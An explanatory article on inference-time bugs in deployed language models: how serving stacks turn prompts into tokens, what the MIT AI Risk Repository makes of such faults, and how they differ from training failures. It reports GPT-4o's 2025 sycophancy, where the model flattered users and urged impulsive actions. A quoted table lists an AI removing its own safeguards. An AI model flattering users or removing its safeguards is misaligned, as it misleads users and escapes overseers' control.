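# Inference-time bugs in deployed AI systems: how they differ from training failures and why they are hard to anticipate

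## How a deployed model produces an answer

An inference-time bug is a fault in the software or hardware that runs a finished AI model. It makes the system's output differ from what the model would produce if that software and hardware worked as intended, so a chatbot may give worse answers on Tuesday than on Monday even though the model hasn't changed. Most of the documented cases involve large language models, which write text by predicting one small piece at a time. Many software and hardware components lie between a user's question and the model's answer, and a fault can occur in any of them.

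### Training, weights and deployment

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple computing units joined by connections of differing strength. Training produces a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that set those strengths. An algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes on its training examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower datasets, or by rewarding outputs they want and penalising ones they don't.

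Inference means running that trained model to produce an output, without changing its weights. When a user corrects a chatbot mid-conversation, the correction changes only the text that the model processes next. Developers can train the model further after its release, but that is a separate operation that produces new weights.

Deploying a trained model means making it available to users, and companies rarely deploy a model by itself. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The serving stack is all the software and hardware between a user's request and the answer, except the model's weights. Its upper layer, the harness, is the product software that assembles the model's input, keeps the conversation history and runs tools. Its lower layer, the inference layer, routes requests to servers,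 runs the program that executes the model on chips, and selects each piece of output.

An inference engine is the program that runs the model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) defines it as standalone software that can load a model of the usual "transformer" design and generate text with it. Well-known examples are vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. These engines use many shortcuts to save time and memory, so engineers check them against a reference implementation, a slower and trusted way of running the same weights. Pape and colleagues use the Transformers library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, as their reference.

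### From a question to a list of numbers

Suppose that a user of a chat product types "What is the capital of Australia?"

The harness handles this message first. It places the message after other text, such as the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, puts general instructions, tool definitions, and details such as the current working directory ahead of the user's message, and resends the whole earlier conversation at every turn. If the user's next message is "How many people live there?", the model can interpret "there" only because the harness has included the first question and its answer.

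The input therefore grows with each turn, but every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (units of text) that one inference call can hold, counting both input and output. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute and continues from that.

At this point the input is still a list of separate messages, but a language model can only continue a single sequence. A chat template converts the list into one string and inserts special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The markers vary by model, even among models fine-tuned from the same base. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse. The template usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

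The tokenizer then splits the string into tokens. A token is typically a common word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. The tokenizer looks up each token in a fixed vocabulary and replaces it with a whole number, its position in that vocabulary. The model receives only these numbers. If the system used another model's tokenizer, the same question would become a different list of numbers, and nothing in the calculations that follow would flag the mistake.

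### Choosing a server

A large service runs many copies of a model, and a router picks one for each request. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* explains that vLLM multiplies the number of requests waiting at each copy by four, adds the number already running, and chooses the copy with the lowest total. A copy with two requests waiting and ten running scores 18, while a copy with none waiting and fifteen running scores 15, so the second copy gets the new request.

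In real services, the copies of a model are often not identical. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes serving the Claude models on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The company also keeps separate pools of servers for short and long inputs. Its routing is "sticky", meaning that once a server has handled a request, follow-up messages will probably go to the same server.

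### Computing a score for every possible token

On the chosen server, the inference engine first processes all the input tokens in parallel, a phase called prefill. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a stack of identical blocks that the data passes through in order. Each block contains an "attention" step, which relates each token to the tokens before it. For every token, this step produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the calculations for all later tokens reuse.

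The engine stores these lists in memory, in a structure called the KV cache. After prefill, it starts the decode phase, where each step processes only the newest token and reads the earlier results from the cache. Without the cache, the engine would have to reprocess the entire conversation for every new token.

vLLM divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and keeps a record of which blocks belong to which request. It can also reuse blocks between requests. If thousands of users share one long system prompt, the engine computes the keys and values for it once, labels each block with a short fingerprint of its tokens and of the blocks before it, and looks up the fingerprint when the same opening text comes in again. This saves a great deal of computation, provided that the fingerprint leads to the right block.

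Engines also save time by computing several requests together as a batch. Each decode step has to load all the model's weights from memory, even to produce a single token, and batching lets many requests share one load. Gordic explains that vLLM joins the requests in a batch into one long sequence, then uses position numbers and masks to restrict each request's attention to its own tokens. The batch changes as new requests arrive and old ones finish, so the question about Australia might be processed with five other requests in one step and forty in the next.

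The arithmetic runs in kernels, small programs that each carry out an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular kind of chip. Engineers write some kernels by hand, and others come from a compiler, which translates a description of the model's operations into instructions for the chip and rearranges them to run faster. Anthropic notes that XLA, the compiler for Google's TPUs, can also change the numerical precision of some operations when that makes them run faster on the hardware.

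Numerical precision is the amount of detail with which a computer stores each number. The fp32 format uses 32 bits per number, while fp16 and bf16 use 16, which halves the memory. The two 16-bit formats divide their bits differently between precision and range. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), fp16 holds about 3.3 decimal digits but nothing larger than 65,504, while bf16 holds about 2.4 digits and covers the same range as fp32.

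The 16-bit formats keep so few digits that they round heavily. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of 1.00012, which fp32 stores almost exactly and both 16-bit formats store as 1. Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. Their three numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 show this in bf16, where the next number above 1 is 1.0078125. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078125. If the engine instead adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 as well. The totals differ even though the code is correct in both cases.

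Kernels add up very long lists of numbers, and Gond and colleagues explain that many of them change the order of addition with the size of the batch. The same question can therefore produce slightly different values depending on how many other requests are processed with it. This numerical variation is a normal feature of fast inference.

Operators sometimes reduce precision further through quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers in a coarser format, such as 8 bits instead of 16. They can quantize both the weights and the KV cache. For large models and long inputs, the cache becomes a main limit on how many requests a server can handle (*Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving*, 2026). A quantized model is an approximation of the trained model, and its operator accepts some loss of accuracy to save memory.

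### Picking one token

The output of all this arithmetic is a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A higher logit means a more likely next token, but logits are not yet probabilities, since they can be negative and do not add up to 1. A formula called softmax converts them:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how strongly the probabilities favour the tokens with the highest logits. The engine then samples the next token, which means picking it at random in proportion to the probabilities.

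Real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, but an invented vocabulary of five is enough to show the calculation. Suppose that, after the question about Australia, the logits are 6 for "Canberra" and 4, 2.5, 2 and 1 for the other tokens, with the temperature at 1. The exponential of 6 is about 403.4, and the five exponentials add up to about 480.3, so "Canberra" gets a probability of 403.4 / 480.3, or 0.840.

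| Token | Logit | Probability | Running total | Probability after top-p of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| Sydney | 4 | 0.114 | 0.954 | 0.114 |
| The | 2.5 | 0.025 | 0.979 | 0.026 |
| Melbourne | 2 | 0.015 | 0.994 | 0.015 |
| teapot | 1 | 0.006 | 1.000 | removed |

The last column shows the effect of top-p sampling, a method from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). It starts with the most probable token and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Anthropic gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical values for Claude. With a threshold of 0.99, the first three tokens total only 0.979. Adding "Melbourne" brings the total to 0.994, so the method keeps these four tokens and drops "teapot". The engine then divides the four remaining probabilities by 0.994 so that they add up to 1 again.

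Then it draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.845 selects "Canberra", and one from 0.845 up to 0.959 selects "Sydney". In this made-up case, a system working correctly would open with a wrong city, Sydney or Melbourne, in about one run out of eight.

Top-k sampling is a simpler filter that keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. With $k$ set to 2, it would keep only "Canberra" and "Sydney", regardless of how much probability they had. Temperature changes the whole distribution. Before any filtering, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.98, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.57. At a temperature of zero, vLLM ignores top-p and top-k and always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

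Two engines with identical settings could still draw from different lists of tokens if they apply these operations in a different order. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) defines top-p on the model's original probabilities and applies the temperature only to the tokens that remain. In the example, at a temperature of 0.5, that order keeps four tokens. Applying the temperature first would leave two, because "Canberra" and "Sydney" together would exceed a probability of 0.99.

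Anthropic's models are too large for one chip and run across tens of chips or more, which makes the sorting harder. Different chips hold different parts of the list, and the engine has to combine them to find the top-ranked token.

### The loop, and the way back to the user

The engine adds the chosen token to the sequence and runs another decode step. After "Canberra" it might pick a full stop, and then a special token that marks the end of the answer. The engine stops at that token, or earlier if the output reaches a length limit or contains a phrase the developer has set as a stopping point. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a different choice early on can change everything after it. This effect matters more for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and may repeat the loop thousands of times.

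The engine turns the token numbers back into text, often sending each piece to the user's screen as soon as it is ready. The output may instead be a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or look something up. The harness then runs the tool, adds the result to the input and queries the model again. Tool requests must follow an exact format, which engines can enforce by setting the logit of every token that would break it to minus infinity, so that those tokens can't be picked.

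The weights define only the calculation that turns a list of token numbers into a list of scores. The harness, template and tokenizer determine which numbers go in, the engine and chips carry out the calculation, and the sampling code turns the scores into words. Faults occur at each of these steps, and the weights determine the answer only if every other step works as its engineers intended. As Verma (2026) notes in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a test result can therefore misrepresent a model even when its weights never change.

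## Where the MIT AI Risk Repository places these failures

Researchers, companies and governments have published dozens of lists of what can go wrong with AI, often using different names for the same problem. The MIT AI Risk Repository merges these lists into one public database, which developers and auditors can use as a checklist. Inference-time bugs take up only a small part of it. Most of its categories concern what a model has learned or what people do with it, and few concern the software that runs the model.

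*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal *Patterns*, describes the current version of the repository, which contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The team found 43 through a systematic search, citations and expert suggestions, and later added 31 that other people had recommended. Every document had to propose its own classification of AI risks and cover multiple sectors and kinds of risk. A paper that classified only the faults of serving software would probably not have qualified, however good it was.

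### Two ways of sorting the risks

The Domain Taxonomy, one of the repository's two classifications of risks, groups them by the kind of hazard or harm. It has seven domains, such as misinformation, divided into 24 subdomains. Subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness", covers "AI systems that fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions". Such failures can have serious consequences, especially in critical applications or where a task requires moral reasoning.

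In their supplement, Slattery and colleagues describe several causes of the failures in 7.3. A system may lack a skill its task requires, as when one that schedules hospital patients can't weigh questions of justice. It may meet conditions its training did not cover. Noise, invalid inputs or an attacker's inputs may disrupt it. It may also fail because of "oversights, undetected bugs, or errors in the design process".

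Inference-time bugs fall under 7.3 because of that last phrase, and really because of two words in it. The examples that follow, missing safeguards and poor choices of algorithm or architecture, are design decisions that have little to do with running a system. The supplement cites only two of the 74 documents for the phrase itself.

The Causal Taxonomy sorts the same risks by how they come about, using three factors:

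- **Entity** is whatever causes the risk: a human, an AI system, or "other".
- **Intent** is "intentional" if the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and "unintentional" if it is an unexpected one. Risks with no clear intent go under "other".
- **Timing** is "pre-deployment" if the risk occurs before the AI is deployed, and "post-deployment" if it occurs "after the AI model has been trained and deployed". Risks that occur in both phases, or at no clear time, go under "other".

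A single reviewer assigned each risk exactly one level per factor, based on how the original document presented the risk. Some entries were too vague to classify, so the team applied the Causal Taxonomy to only 1,480 of the 1,725 entries and the Domain Taxonomy to 1,506.

In the 2026 version, subdomain 7.3 accounts for 8% of the risks, tied with exposure to toxic content for the largest share, and 56% of the documents mention it. Of all the risks, 62% are post-deployment, 13% are pre-deployment and 25% are "other". These figures have changed slightly as the collection has grown. An earlier version, with 1,612 risks, had 9% in 7.3 and the same 62% after deployment, while the trade article *MIT Calls AI Risk Considerable Concern* gives older figures of 65% after deployment and 10% before.

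### The origin of the timing factor

The timing factor goes back to a matrix of the ways an AI system could become dangerous, in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015). The paper, published at a workshop in 2016, is mostly about people who deliberately build harmful AI, but it also covers ordinary faults. The examples below are Yampolskiy's.

| Stage | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
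|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | An insider sabotages the software | The source code contains bugs, or the goals conflict with human values | Someone obtains a complete AI from an unknown source, such as an alien signal | A system that improves itself develops its own goals |
| After deployment | Hackers corrupt a safe system | Undetected bugs remain, or the system misinterprets a command | A cosmic ray or a manufacturing defect flips a bit in the hardware | A superhuman system removes its own safeguards |

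Bugs appear in both rows of the "by mistake" column. The rows are meant to separate systems by when they acquired their bad properties. A bug that survives testing was present before launch, so it should belong in the upper row. But Yampolskiy also puts undetected bugs in the lower row, because a deployed system "may still contain" them. He concedes that the division is not clear-cut and that problems can arise at both stages.

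Slattery and colleagues started from this matrix because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited, then revised it as they tried it on samples of risks. They separated who causes a risk from whether anyone intended it. Their coders found the term "cause" too broad because it seemed to include intent and timing, so the team replaced it with "actor". They changed "actor" to "entity" after an expert objected that an AI system can be a mere tool. The team also cut each factor to two main levels plus "other", which removed the separate category for the environment, so a cosmic ray would presumably now be classified as "other".

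The MIT levels also record when a risk occurs, rather than when a system became dangerous, as Yampolskiy's rows do. Yampolskiy had not defined deployment, so the MIT team took it to begin when end users, not just developers, are using a product. They didn't settle how to classify a fault that exists before deployment and causes trouble after it.

### What entries in 7.3 look like

PromptRiskDB, a separate website that reproduces entries from the database, shows how the coders labelled individual risks in 7.3. One entry concerns "technical AI hazards", the root causes of technical deficiencies in a system. Its example is overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training data. The coders labelled this entry AI, unintentional and pre-deployment.

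Another PromptRiskDB entry covers the risk of substantial damage if AI systems in transport or power networks fail or malfunction. According to a third entry, from a framework that describes "harm caused by incompetent systems", there will be cascading errors that a human supervisor could not easily prevent, and most advanced models are far less reliable than engineers normally require. Both entries have the labels AI, unintentional and post-deployment. PromptRiskDB's *Risks from models and algorithms (Risks of robustness)*, also labelled post-deployment, concerns neural networks that perform worse in complex and changing operating environments.

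None of these four entries mentions an inference engine, a compiler or a faulty chip. The entry on transport and power comes closest, since a "malfunction" could have any technical cause. Slattery and colleagues name parts of the serving stack under subdomain 2.2, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks". Their examples include graphics processors and deep learning frameworks such as PyTorch, which they treat as weak points that an attacker might exploit.

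### Coding a serving bug

Suppose an engineer rewrites a chatbot's top-p code three months after release to make it faster. The new code has a bug that occasionally removes the most probable token. Some users who ask for the capital of Australia now get "Sydney", although the model still gives "Canberra" the highest score.

The straightforward way to code an inference-time bug is as human, unintentional and post-deployment, in subdomain 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness). The table compares these three causal labels with those of the 7.3 risks in the 2026 version of the repository.

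| Factor | Label for the bug | Share of 7.3 risks with this label | Most common alternative in 7.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | 18% | AI, 66% |
| Intent | Unintentional | 72% | Other, 23% |
| Timing | Post-deployment | 52% | Other, 26% |

For **entity**, "human" is the better label, provided that the person classifying the failure knows what happened. Slattery and colleagues attribute a risk to humans when it follows from a human choice such as poor training data, and a faulty code change is at least as direct a cause. If the engineer restores the old code, the wrong answers stop and the weights don't change. There is also a case for "AI", because the chatbot produced the wrong answer and Slattery and colleagues count harmful output as an action of the AI system. "Human" is an unusual label in 7.3, where only 15% of the risks are both human and unintentional, while 50% are unintentional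 and due to an AI system.

The coder often won't know the cause. Someone who has only the users' complaints would reasonably choose "AI". A general warning that complex software can degrade a model might get "other". *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public page for the database, reserves that label for causes that are ambiguous or neither human nor AI. Slattery and colleagues apply it to a very similar sentence about threats from the complex toolchain used to develop language models. The same fault can therefore get three different labels, depending on how much the person describing it knew.

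The "unintentional" label for intent is the easiest of the labels to defend, because the engineer was pursuing speed and did not expect wrong answers. Operators do expect quantization to reduce accuracy, so that loss is intentional by the MIT definition, even though nobody wants it for its own sake.

**Timing.** The top-p error falls after launch whether timing refers to the cause or the effect, since the engineer introduced it and users suffered from it after launch. A latent defect can have its cause before launch and its effect afterward, because it does nothing until something else triggers it. For example, a compiler might contain an error before a chatbot's launch that starts to spoil answers only when engineers change some other code months later.

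If timing refers to the cause, this defect is pre-deployment. Slattery and colleagues give some support to that reading, since their example of a pre-deployment risk is a vulnerability caused by coding errors. If timing refers to the effect, the defect is post-deployment, which fits their definition of timing as the stage when a risk occurs. Someone classifying the defect might also choose "other" because the defect and its effects together span both phases.

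"Post-deployment" seems the best of the three labels, because the risk is that users get worse answers, which can happen only after launch. The energy use of generative models, which Slattery and colleagues give as an example of "other", is different because that harm happens in both phases. Still, the label hides a practical difference, since the compiler's error could have been found before launch and the top-p error could not. An incident record would need two dates, one for when the fault entered the system and one for when it first affected an answer.

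Deployment is also hard to date for software that several models share. If a code change in August introduced a bug three months after one model's launch and a week before another's, the bug would be a post-deployment problem for the older model and a pre-deployment problem for the newer one. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their timing levels simplify a process in which developers keep monitoring, retraining and updating their models.

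The definition of subdomain 7.3 fits these failures better than its name does, because the definition concerns AI systems, and a system includes its serving stack. "Lack of capability" poorly describes a model that ranks "Canberra" first. "Robustness" is apt, because a fault that appears only on certain servers, or only when a batch reaches a certain size, is a failure to perform reliably under varying conditions.

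Subdomain 7.3 fits the fault as a whole better than subdomain 3.1, "false or misleading information", because the same bug that produces a wrong fact could also break a line of program code or garble a tool request. Subdomain 3.1 is still a strong alternative. A user who now believes that Sydney is the capital has been misinformed, and Slattery and colleagues list sampling strategies that introduce randomness as one source of such errors. Coders had to put each risk in its single most relevant subdomain, and for one wrong fact that might well be 3.1.

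The security subdomain, 2.2, explicitly covers toolchains and hardware, but it requires a vulnerability that someone can exploit, with results such as unauthorized access or manipulation of the system. The top-p error has no attacker, so 2.2 is a weaker fit than 7.3. Coders labelled 75% of the risks in 2.2 intentional, against 5% in 7.3. If an outsider learned to trigger the error on demand and used it to obtain unsafe outputs, 2.2 would become the better choice. A faulty cache lookup that exposed one customer's conversation to another would belong in 2.1, which covers leaks of sensitive information.

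### Documented risks and reported incidents

The repository's percentages are shares of risk descriptions, so they don't measure how often anything happens. If ten frameworks each list unreliable output as a risk, the database gains ten entries. A serving bug that affects millions of people adds no entry unless a qualifying framework describes it. Slattery and colleagues did not try to measure likelihood or severity, and the 62% means only that most of the risk descriptions in these frameworks place the risk after deployment.

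The MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker is a better source for actual events. It uses a language model to read reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases that outside contributors submit, and classify each incident by the two MIT taxonomies. The AI Incident Database lists 988 incidents with these labels, and 958 of them (97%) are post-deployment. This is to be expected, since a product usually has to be in use before it can hurt someone and attract a report. Because the "post-deployment" label applies to nearly every incident, it does very little to distinguish inference-time bugs from other failures in the data.

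Subdomain 7.3 is much more prominent among incidents than among documented risks. It accounts for 253 of the 988 incidents, about 26%, more than any other subdomain on the page. Those 253 are nearly all of the 261 incidents in the seventh domain, which also includes misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities. The label is therefore very broad, and the count doesn't show how many incidents came from serving software.

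The share of reported incidents in 7.3 fell between 2021 and 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Over the same period, the share of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year, and systems that generate video, voices or images came to account for around half of all reported incidents. The number of reliability failures could have grown while their share fell, so the smaller share does not mean that AI systems became more reliable.

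The reports are also a skewed sample because people submit them voluntarily. NIST's *Global perspective AI incident management risks responses and gaps*, a slide deck from the US standards agency, says that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported. Silent errors are especially likely to be missing, since a user who gets a slightly worse answer may not realize anything went wrong.

Evidence on how well language models do this kind of classification is limited. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents and then agreed on a final label for each. The team compared the classifications of eight language models with these final labels. On the Causal Taxonomy, every model agreed with the final labels more often than the two reviewers had initially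 agreed with each other. On subdomains, the models that fell below the reviewers' initial rate of agreement did so by about one incident.

With ten incidents, however, a single changed answer moves a score by ten percentage points, and only two of the ten came from the domain that contains 7.3. The pilot also gave reviewers and models only the incident reports. If a report doesn't include enough information to tell whether the weights or the server caused a strange answer, no classifier can determine the cause from that report.

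### Would finer stages help?

*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a classification of AI safety risks for India based partly on the MIT repository, divides the timeline more finely. It defines timing as the stage where a risk originates, and it has three stages. "Development" covers risks from model training and gaps in the data. "Deployment" covers risks that emerge as an organisation puts the system into operation, such as a poor match between its outputs and local conditions. "Usage" covers risks from people's interaction with the system, including overreliance and deliberate misuse.

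This removes the ambiguity between cause and effect and separates operators' actions from users' actions, which the MIT scheme groups together under "post-deployment". The top-p error would go under "deployment" if that stage includes maintenance after the initial rollout. The latent compiler error still doesn't clearly fit any stage. It originated before launch, but Aggarwal and colleagues define "development" in terms of training and data, and a compiler error involves neither. Extra stages are of limited use here unless one of them covers building and maintaining the software that runs the model.

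As a practical test, Aggarwal and colleagues also count something as an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. They treat the physical destruction of infrastructure as an operational risk instead, because its cause lies outside the system's design. Yet their list of safety risks includes power cuts that interrupt lessons on smart boards, and school tablets with an operating system too old to install a learning app, so the boundary between the two categories is not firm.

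Whether the top-p error passes the test depends on what counts as a new version. If only new weights count, the error fails, because retraining would leave the faulty code in place. If a repaired server also counts, the error passes. But so does any defect that developers could remove by retraining, so the test can't then distinguish a fault in the serving stack from one in the weights.

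## What separates an inference-time bug from a training failure

An inference-time bug is an unintended fault in the serving stack that makes a system behave differently from how it would if its weights were run as intended. A training failure is an undesirable behaviour that comes from the weights, so it appears even when the serving stack runs them correctly. Users often can't tell which one they are seeing.

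### A training failure that appeared after release

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT began to flatter people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April the company changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem. On 28 April it began returning to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

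The flattery came from new post-training, which rewarded the model for responses that scored well on several signals. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A few days earlier, OpenAI had written in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

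GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, so this failure would naturally count as post-deployment under the MIT classification. But it was not an inference-time bug, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the servers ran the new weights incorrectly. "Inference-time" describes where the fault lies rather than when the failure occurs, so an inference-time bug can also happen before deployment, such as when a faulty inference engine spoils the tests of an unreleased model.

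In everyday speech, "bug" can mean either an inference-time fault or a training failure. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called the GPT-4o episode an "AI personality bug" and compared OpenAI's report to a good outage postmortem.

### The parts of the definition

"Its weights" means the weights that the operator intended to run. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied silent errors in the engines vLLM and SGLang. In one case, SGLang divided a Qwen model between two groups of chips, and on one group it failed to load the weights of the final layer, which computes the token scores. The weights in memory were wrong although the model file was intact. This still counts as an inference-time bug because loading the weights is part of serving the model. The GPT-4o update was not an inference-time bug, because OpenAI intended to run those weights but disliked the result.

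The fault also has to be unintended. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta released. In summer 2024, 11 of the 31 produced a different distribution of outputs. Some differed from the original more than an entirely different language model would have. These results don't show how many of the 11 had bugs, because a provider may deliberately quantize a model to save money or watermark its text. Finding out which differences were mistakes would require the providers' records.

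Numerical variation is not in itself a fault, but the boundary between the two is blurred. Gu and colleagues attribute about 19% of the silent errors they studied to unstable low-precision arithmetic, with no logical defect in the code. In one case from their test set, vLLM computed a long running total in bf16, and the rounding errors built up until the results no longer matched the reference. Each addition was correct for its format, but choosing such a coarse format for a long sum can reasonably be called a fault, and the developers treated it as one.

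Finally, the system's behaviour must differ from what the weights would otherwise produce. A bug present since launch qualifies even though users never saw a change. A latent defect qualifies only once something triggers it.

### Comparing distributions of outputs

A single bad answer doesn't prove there is a bug, because sampling produces some bad answers even when everything works. In the earlier made-up example about the capital of Australia, a correct system with top-p sampling opens with "Canberra" 84.5% of the time. In 1,000 runs, that means about 845 times, with a standard deviation of about 11. If only 700 answers open that way, chance is not a plausible explanation.

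The comparison is therefore between two distributions. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the weights, run under the intended settings, answer prompt $x$ with text $y$, and let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the same probability for the deployed system. Gao and colleagues draw samples from both and test whether $P = Q$. Exact equality is too strict for defining a bug, since rounding makes even two correct servers differ slightly. The condition has to allow for that:

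$$d(Q, P) > \tau$$

Here $d$ is some measure of the distance between the distributions, and $\tau$ is the largest distance that numerical variation can explain.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) proposes a way to set such a limit. It starts from a specification that fixes the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed. A verifier runs this specification on trusted hardware, in every configuration it considers acceptable, and records how much the results vary. If a provider's outputs deviate by more than that, the verifier concludes that the provider departed from the specification.

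The limit on numerical variation depends on which setups the verifier accepts. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed two types of Nvidia chip for one Qwen model, the permitted range widened. They could still detect large departures, such as storing the weights in 4 bits, but a provider using a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 became harder to detect. If the limit is wide enough, a small bug can be mistaken for normal numerical variation.

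It also matters which servers the comparison covers. If a fraction $f$ of requests reaches faulty servers with output distribution $B$, the system as a whole has the distribution

$$Q = (1 - f)P + fB$$

One of the faults that Anthropic found in August 2025 initially affected about 0.8% of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model. Suppose that servers handling 0.8% of requests had a fault and never opened an answer with "Canberra". The overall share of answers opening with that word would fall only from 84.5% to 83.8%, a drop that 1,000 runs could not reliably detect. On the faulty servers alone, the share would be zero, and a handful of runs would be enough to detect the fault. Engineers therefore learn more by comparing individual servers or configurations.

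### Replay

Replay means running the same weights on the same input in a reference implementation. If the reference behaves normally and the deployed system doesn't, the bug is in the serving stack.

Gu and colleagues illustrate this with Google's Gemma 3 model and an arithmetic problem about a food order. The food cost $20, and a 20% fee and a $5 tip brought the total to $29. Gemma 3 answered correctly when it ran in the Transformers library, but in vLLM it gave $45 for the food and $100 for the total. This happened because vLLM limited how far back the model's attention could reach in every layer, when the limit should have applied to only some. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, fell by nearly 30%. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the error.

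If OpenAI's explanation is right, replaying the April GPT-4o weights on a correct engine would reproduce the flattery.

Replay can miss a bug, however, if the reference run lacks the condition that triggers it. One of Anthropic's bugs, in the compiler for Google's TPU chips, appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behavior also changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the code change there as a precaution. Gu and colleagues likewise consider comparison with a reference less suitable for hardware corruption and for bugs that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations.

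Replay can also make sound weights look faulty. Gu and colleagues traced another loss of accuracy in Gemma 3 to vLLM's failure to add a special token that marks the start of the input. An engineer who copied vLLM's list of tokens into the reference would leave out the same token, get similarly poor answers, and conclude that the model was weak. To avoid this, the engineer has to start the replay from the user's original messages and rebuild the input independently of vLLM.

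The method also relies on a trustworthy reference. Pape and colleagues found no engine that matched Transformers on every benchmark, so a small mismatch is weak evidence of a bug. An error in Transformers itself would make correct engines look faulty. Outsiders can't run the test on closed models because they don't have the weights.

### Remedy

Engineers can fix an inference-time bug by repairing the software, reversing a change or correcting a setting. Only a training failure requires them to change the model's weights. Anthropic ended its three incidents by correcting its routing rules, withdrawing a faulty configuration and replacing code that selected tokens, all without further training.

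The GPT-4o episode shows how easily this test can mislead. The flaw was in the model's weights, but OpenAI dealt with the flattery in about two days without training anything new, so from the outside the fix looked just like the repair of a faulty server. OpenAI first changed a prompt, which only steered the flawed model towards better behaviour, and then rolled back the model, which replaced the weights.

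*The ML Test Score*, a 2017 Google paper by Breck, Cai and colleagues, notes that machine-learning teams can roll back the learned model instead of the system's code. A fast recovery therefore doesn't show whether the model or the code was at fault unless the engineers know which one they rolled back. If a release changed both and they rolled both back together, they would have to restore one at a time to find out.

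Further training can also hide a serving bug. Suppose an engine puts the wrong markers between the turns of a conversation, and the developer trains the model further on conversations with those same markers. The model's scores might recover even though the engine still has the bug. The retrained model could then do worse on an engine that uses the correct markers.

### Spread

Whether an inference-time bug appears usually depends on the server, the time or the settings, while a training failure usually depends on the kind of prompt. During Anthropic's compiler bug, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Another Anthropic bug put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, but only for requests sent to Anthropic's own service, not through Amazon or Google.

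By contrast, once OpenAI had finished rolling out the updated GPT-4o, every server that ran it had the weights that made it flatter users. Conversations still varied, so someone who asked for the boiling point of water would have had less reason to notice the flattery than someone who described a doubtful business plan.

A gradual rollout disrupts this pattern. While OpenAI was introducing the update on 24 and 25 April, some users had the new weights and others still had the old ones, so the flattery would have looked like a problem with particular servers. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse in some cases, so two people could have sent the same message to the same weights and received different amounts of praise.

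A serving bug can also affect only some kinds of prompt. For example, a fault in the code that prepares images would affect only prompts with images. And if every server runs the same faulty program, no server stands out.

### Point by point

| | Inference-time bug | Training failure |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the fault? | In the serving stack | In the weights |
| Who notices it? | Often only people whose requests reach certain servers or use certain settings | Potentially everyone who uses those weights, mostly on certain kinds of prompt |
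| Can engineers reproduce it? | Sometimes only with the original hardware and load | Usually, on any correct engine, given enough samples |
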